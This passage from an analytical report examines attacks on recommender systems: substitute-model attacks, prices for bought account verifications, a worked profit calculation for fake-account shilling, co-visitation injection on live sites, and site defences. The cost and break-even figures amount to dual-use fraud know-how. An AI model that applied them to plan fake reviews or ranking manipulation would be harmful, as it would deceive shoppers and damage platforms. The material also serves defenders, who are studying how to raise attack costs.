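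An attacker may not need users' ratings. In *Reverse Attack* (2021), Zhang, Yuan and colleagues describe an attacker who records only the recommendations that a site shows to ordinary visitors and uses them to train a substitute model that estimates which items the site treats as similar. They collected recommendations from several live sites to test the substitute but, for ethical reasons, attacked only recommenders that they had trained on public datasets. The attack worked against all nine algorithms tested and did better than rival attacks that used knowledge of both the algorithm and the training data. This counts against the hypothesis that more knowledge brings more exposure. However, on sites that base recommendations on each user's own history, the attacker has to create accounts and enter ratings to collect the data.

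### The price of an account

Most platforms check a new account by sending a code to a phone number, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a paper in *Science*. The paper's Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what sellers charge for passing this check on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

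| Average by platform, worldwide | Price per check | Average by country, all platforms | Price per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Shopify | $0.08 | Russia | $0.08 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 | United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 | United States | $0.26 |
| Amazon | $0.12 | Australia | $3.24 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | Japan | $4.93 |

These prices cover passing one check, so they understate the cost of an account that lasts long enough to influence recommendations. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, only 21% of attempts succeeded with one large provider, compared with over 90% with another. At 21%, each working account takes almost five attempts on average, so a price of $0.12 per attempt becomes $0.57 per working account if the buyer also pays for failures.

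The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. Raising the British price to the Japanese level would add $48,300 to the cost of 10,000 accounts, but only about $2,400 to the cost of 500. Photo ID rules work best where an account's country matters. An account registered in one country can be active on Facebook in another, so a buyer can buy wherever accounts are cheapest. In April 2025, the United Kingdom became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards used in this trade.

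A 2022 study cited by the University of Cambridge found that ten euros bought about 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical social media post. That is about a hundredth of a cent per view and five cents per comment. This suggests that recommenders that learn from views are much cheaper to attack than those that learn from written reviews. But a shilling attack needs accounts whose histories the attacker has chosen, and bulk views may not come from such accounts.

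### How a site can raise the price

A site can make each fake account more expensive by requiring phone checks and limiting registrations from one device. If it accepted at most ten new accounts a day from each device, creating 500 accounts on one device would take 50 days. Creating 10,000 would take 1,000 days on one device or ten days on 100 devices. Limits on how quickly an account can rate items add further delay, but the attacker can wait it out on all the accounts at once.

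A purchase requirement raises the cost of an attack much more, because the attacker must buy every product they rate. Aiolli and colleagues assume that adding a rating costs less than adding a profile, which is reasonable where ratings are free. Wu and colleagues, who emphasise purchase requirements, treat profiles with many ratings as expensive. If an account costs $0.12 and the attacker must buy 20 products at $5 each, the purchases cost $100, more than 800 times as much as the account.

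A purchase requirement adds the most cost for the filler and selected items. A seller who buys its own product recovers most of the price, apart from fees and the cost of the goods, but not the money it spends on other sellers' products. A fake profile still needs ratings of those products, because without them nothing links it to real users. They are also the items that most attack methods are designed to choose well.

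### When an attack pays

In 2004, Lam and Riedl hoped for a cost-benefit analysis of shilling, and Hurley, O'Mahony and Silvestre provided one in *Attacking Recommender Systems* (2007). They studied how the number of inserted ratings affects an attack's success and compared the attacker's gain with the financial cost of inserting them. They found that attackers can profit even when they pay for the ratings. Aiolli and colleagues say the paper concludes only that larger catalogues make attacks more expensive, which leaves out the finding about profit. Both findings can be true, since a higher cost reduces profit without necessarily eliminating it.

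A simple version of the calculation, for use with current prices, is

$$\text{profit}=Nv-Ac_a-Rc_r$$

where $N$ is the number of additional people who see the target item, $v$ is the attacker's average gain from each of them, $A$ is the number of accounts, $R$ is the number of ratings, and $c_a$ and $c_r$ are the costs of one account and one rating.

Consider a site with a million users, where a 1% attack needs 10,000 accounts and a 0.05% attack needs 500. The table assumes that:

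- each account costs $0.12, the average price of a phone check for Amazon, and every check succeeds;
- each fake profile contains 20 ratings;
- a required purchase costs $5, and the attacker recovers none of it;
- 2% of the additional people who see the item buy it, at a profit of $10 per sale, so $v$ is $0.20;
- data, computing and labour cost nothing.

| | 10,000 accounts | 500 accounts |
|---|---|---|
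| Ratings to enter | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost of accounts | $1,200 | $60 |
| Cost of purchases, if required | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |
| People needed to break even, no purchases | 6,000 | 300 |
| People needed to break even, with purchases | 5,006,000 | 250,300 |

Without purchases, the larger attack breaks even if it reaches 0.6% of users. Experiments with 1% fake users have produced results above and below that figure. Fang and colleagues' attack reached 25.7% of users on Amazon music data when the attacker knew the model, but in Zhang, Cao and colleagues' test on Yelp data, no attack on matrix factorisation reached more than 0.22%. Mao and colleagues' results imply that the smaller attack would reach between about 40 and 1,100 additional people, so it could make a profit against one recommender and a loss against another.

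With purchases, the larger attack would lose money even if every user on the site saw the item. The smaller one would have to reach a quarter of them to break even. This would change if the profit per sale were higher, or if the recommendations stayed up for months and brought repeated sales. At $1,000 profit per sale, for example, the smaller attack would need to reach about 2,500 additional people.

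Entering the ratings by hand could cost more than the accounts. At 30 seconds per rating, a person would need about 1,670 hours to enter 200,000 ratings and 83 hours to enter 10,000. An attacker who automates the work saves those hours but faces the site's bot detection.

### What happened on live sites

In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) tested an attack on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn and reported that it was feasible and effective. The attack targets "people who viewed this also viewed" recommendations, which depend on how often visitors view two items together. It adds fake joint views instead of user profiles, so it is closely related to shilling but is not a form of it. The researchers repeatedly added views and checked the results for about 21 days.

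They distinguished three kinds of attacker by what each can see. An insider knows how often visitors view each pair of items together. An outsider on YouTube sees how popular each video is and which videos the site recommends beside it, while one on Amazon or eBay sees only the recommendations. Zhang and colleagues object that the version of the attack for those with the least knowledge works only on simplified, linear recommenders.

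Yang and colleagues also proposed ways to make such attacks harder. A site can round its view counts, so that a video with 3,827 views shows "3500+" or "2000+". It can also use CAPTCHAs, look for fake joint views, or count only views from registered users. The last measure would make the cost of this attack depend on the cost of accounts, but it would also ignore genuine visitors who have not signed in.

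A site may also remove fake activity too late. *Doing data science with platforms crumbs* (2022), a study of fake views on YouTube, points out that if the site corrects its view counts more slowly than it updates its recommendations, a promoted video can gain real viewers in the meantime. Those viewers remain after the fake views are removed. The simple profit calculation leaves out this gain.

### Fraud that nobody staged for an experiment

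Researchers can also study fake reviews that real spammers wrote. Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera (2018), in *Who is Really Affected by Fraudulent Reviews?*, trained a matrix factorisation model on Amazon and Yelp reviews with and without those from suspected spammers, who made up 3% to 20% of users.

| Data | Spammers | Prediction shift | Genuine users with worse recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, beauty | 3.3% | 0.122 | 0.7% |
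| Amazon, health | 4.1% | 0.047 | 5.6% |
| Yelp, hotels | 14.9% | 0.150 | 4.0% |
| Yelp, restaurants | 20.3% | 0.133 | 26.6% |

The shifts are far below the 0.5 to 1.5 that the researchers give for simulated attacks, and the researchers consider them too small to promote or demote a product. But real spammers probably had many unrelated targets, and may have been trying to influence people who read reviews rather than a recommender, so the results don't show how well a coordinated attack on one product would work.

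The spammer labels are also uncertain. Shrestha and colleagues took their Yelp labels from the site's own filter. On Amazon, they counted anyone who had written a positive review that few readers found helpful as a spammer, which could include many honest reviewers. They link the harm to the share of spam, but hotel users were harmed less than Amazon health customers, even with more than three times the share of spammers in the hotel data.

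Resnick and Sami (2008) mention a side market in which people could already pay for high ratings on Digg, a site that recommended articles. According to the Cambridge index, sellers of fake accounts in 2025 held some of their largest stocks for Amazon and the games platform Steam, and had millions of verifications available for the United Kingdom and the United States.

The index also shows that account prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections, which the researchers interpret as a sign of demand from influence campaigns. They found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. The index does not measure how many buyers use their accounts to manipulate product recommendations, or whether they succeed.

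### The five points

- Knowledge: 0.5% of a site's pages in the crawling study's attacks, or between about 18 and 2,500 pages. A fifth of the histories on a site with a million users would take at least 200,000 page requests.
- Accounts and ratings: 5% fake users in the crawling study, each rating 5% of the catalogue. At $0.12 per phone check, 10,000 accounts cost $1,200 and 500 cost $60. With 20 required purchases per account at $5 each, the totals rise to about $1 million and $50,000.
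- Computation: almost none for the simple attacks in the crawling study. Page requests and waiting for the site to update take far longer.
- Effect: a shift of about one point with crawled data, but seldom a place in the top ten outside FilmTrust. The co-visitation attack worked on five live sites. Suspected real spam shifted predictions by 0.047 to 0.150.
- Detection: on MovieLens 1M, two standard statistical measures caught 84% to 100% of the random, average and bandwagon profiles built from crawled data, but only 6% to 8% of those copied from real users. Aiolli and colleagues give no false-alarm rate.
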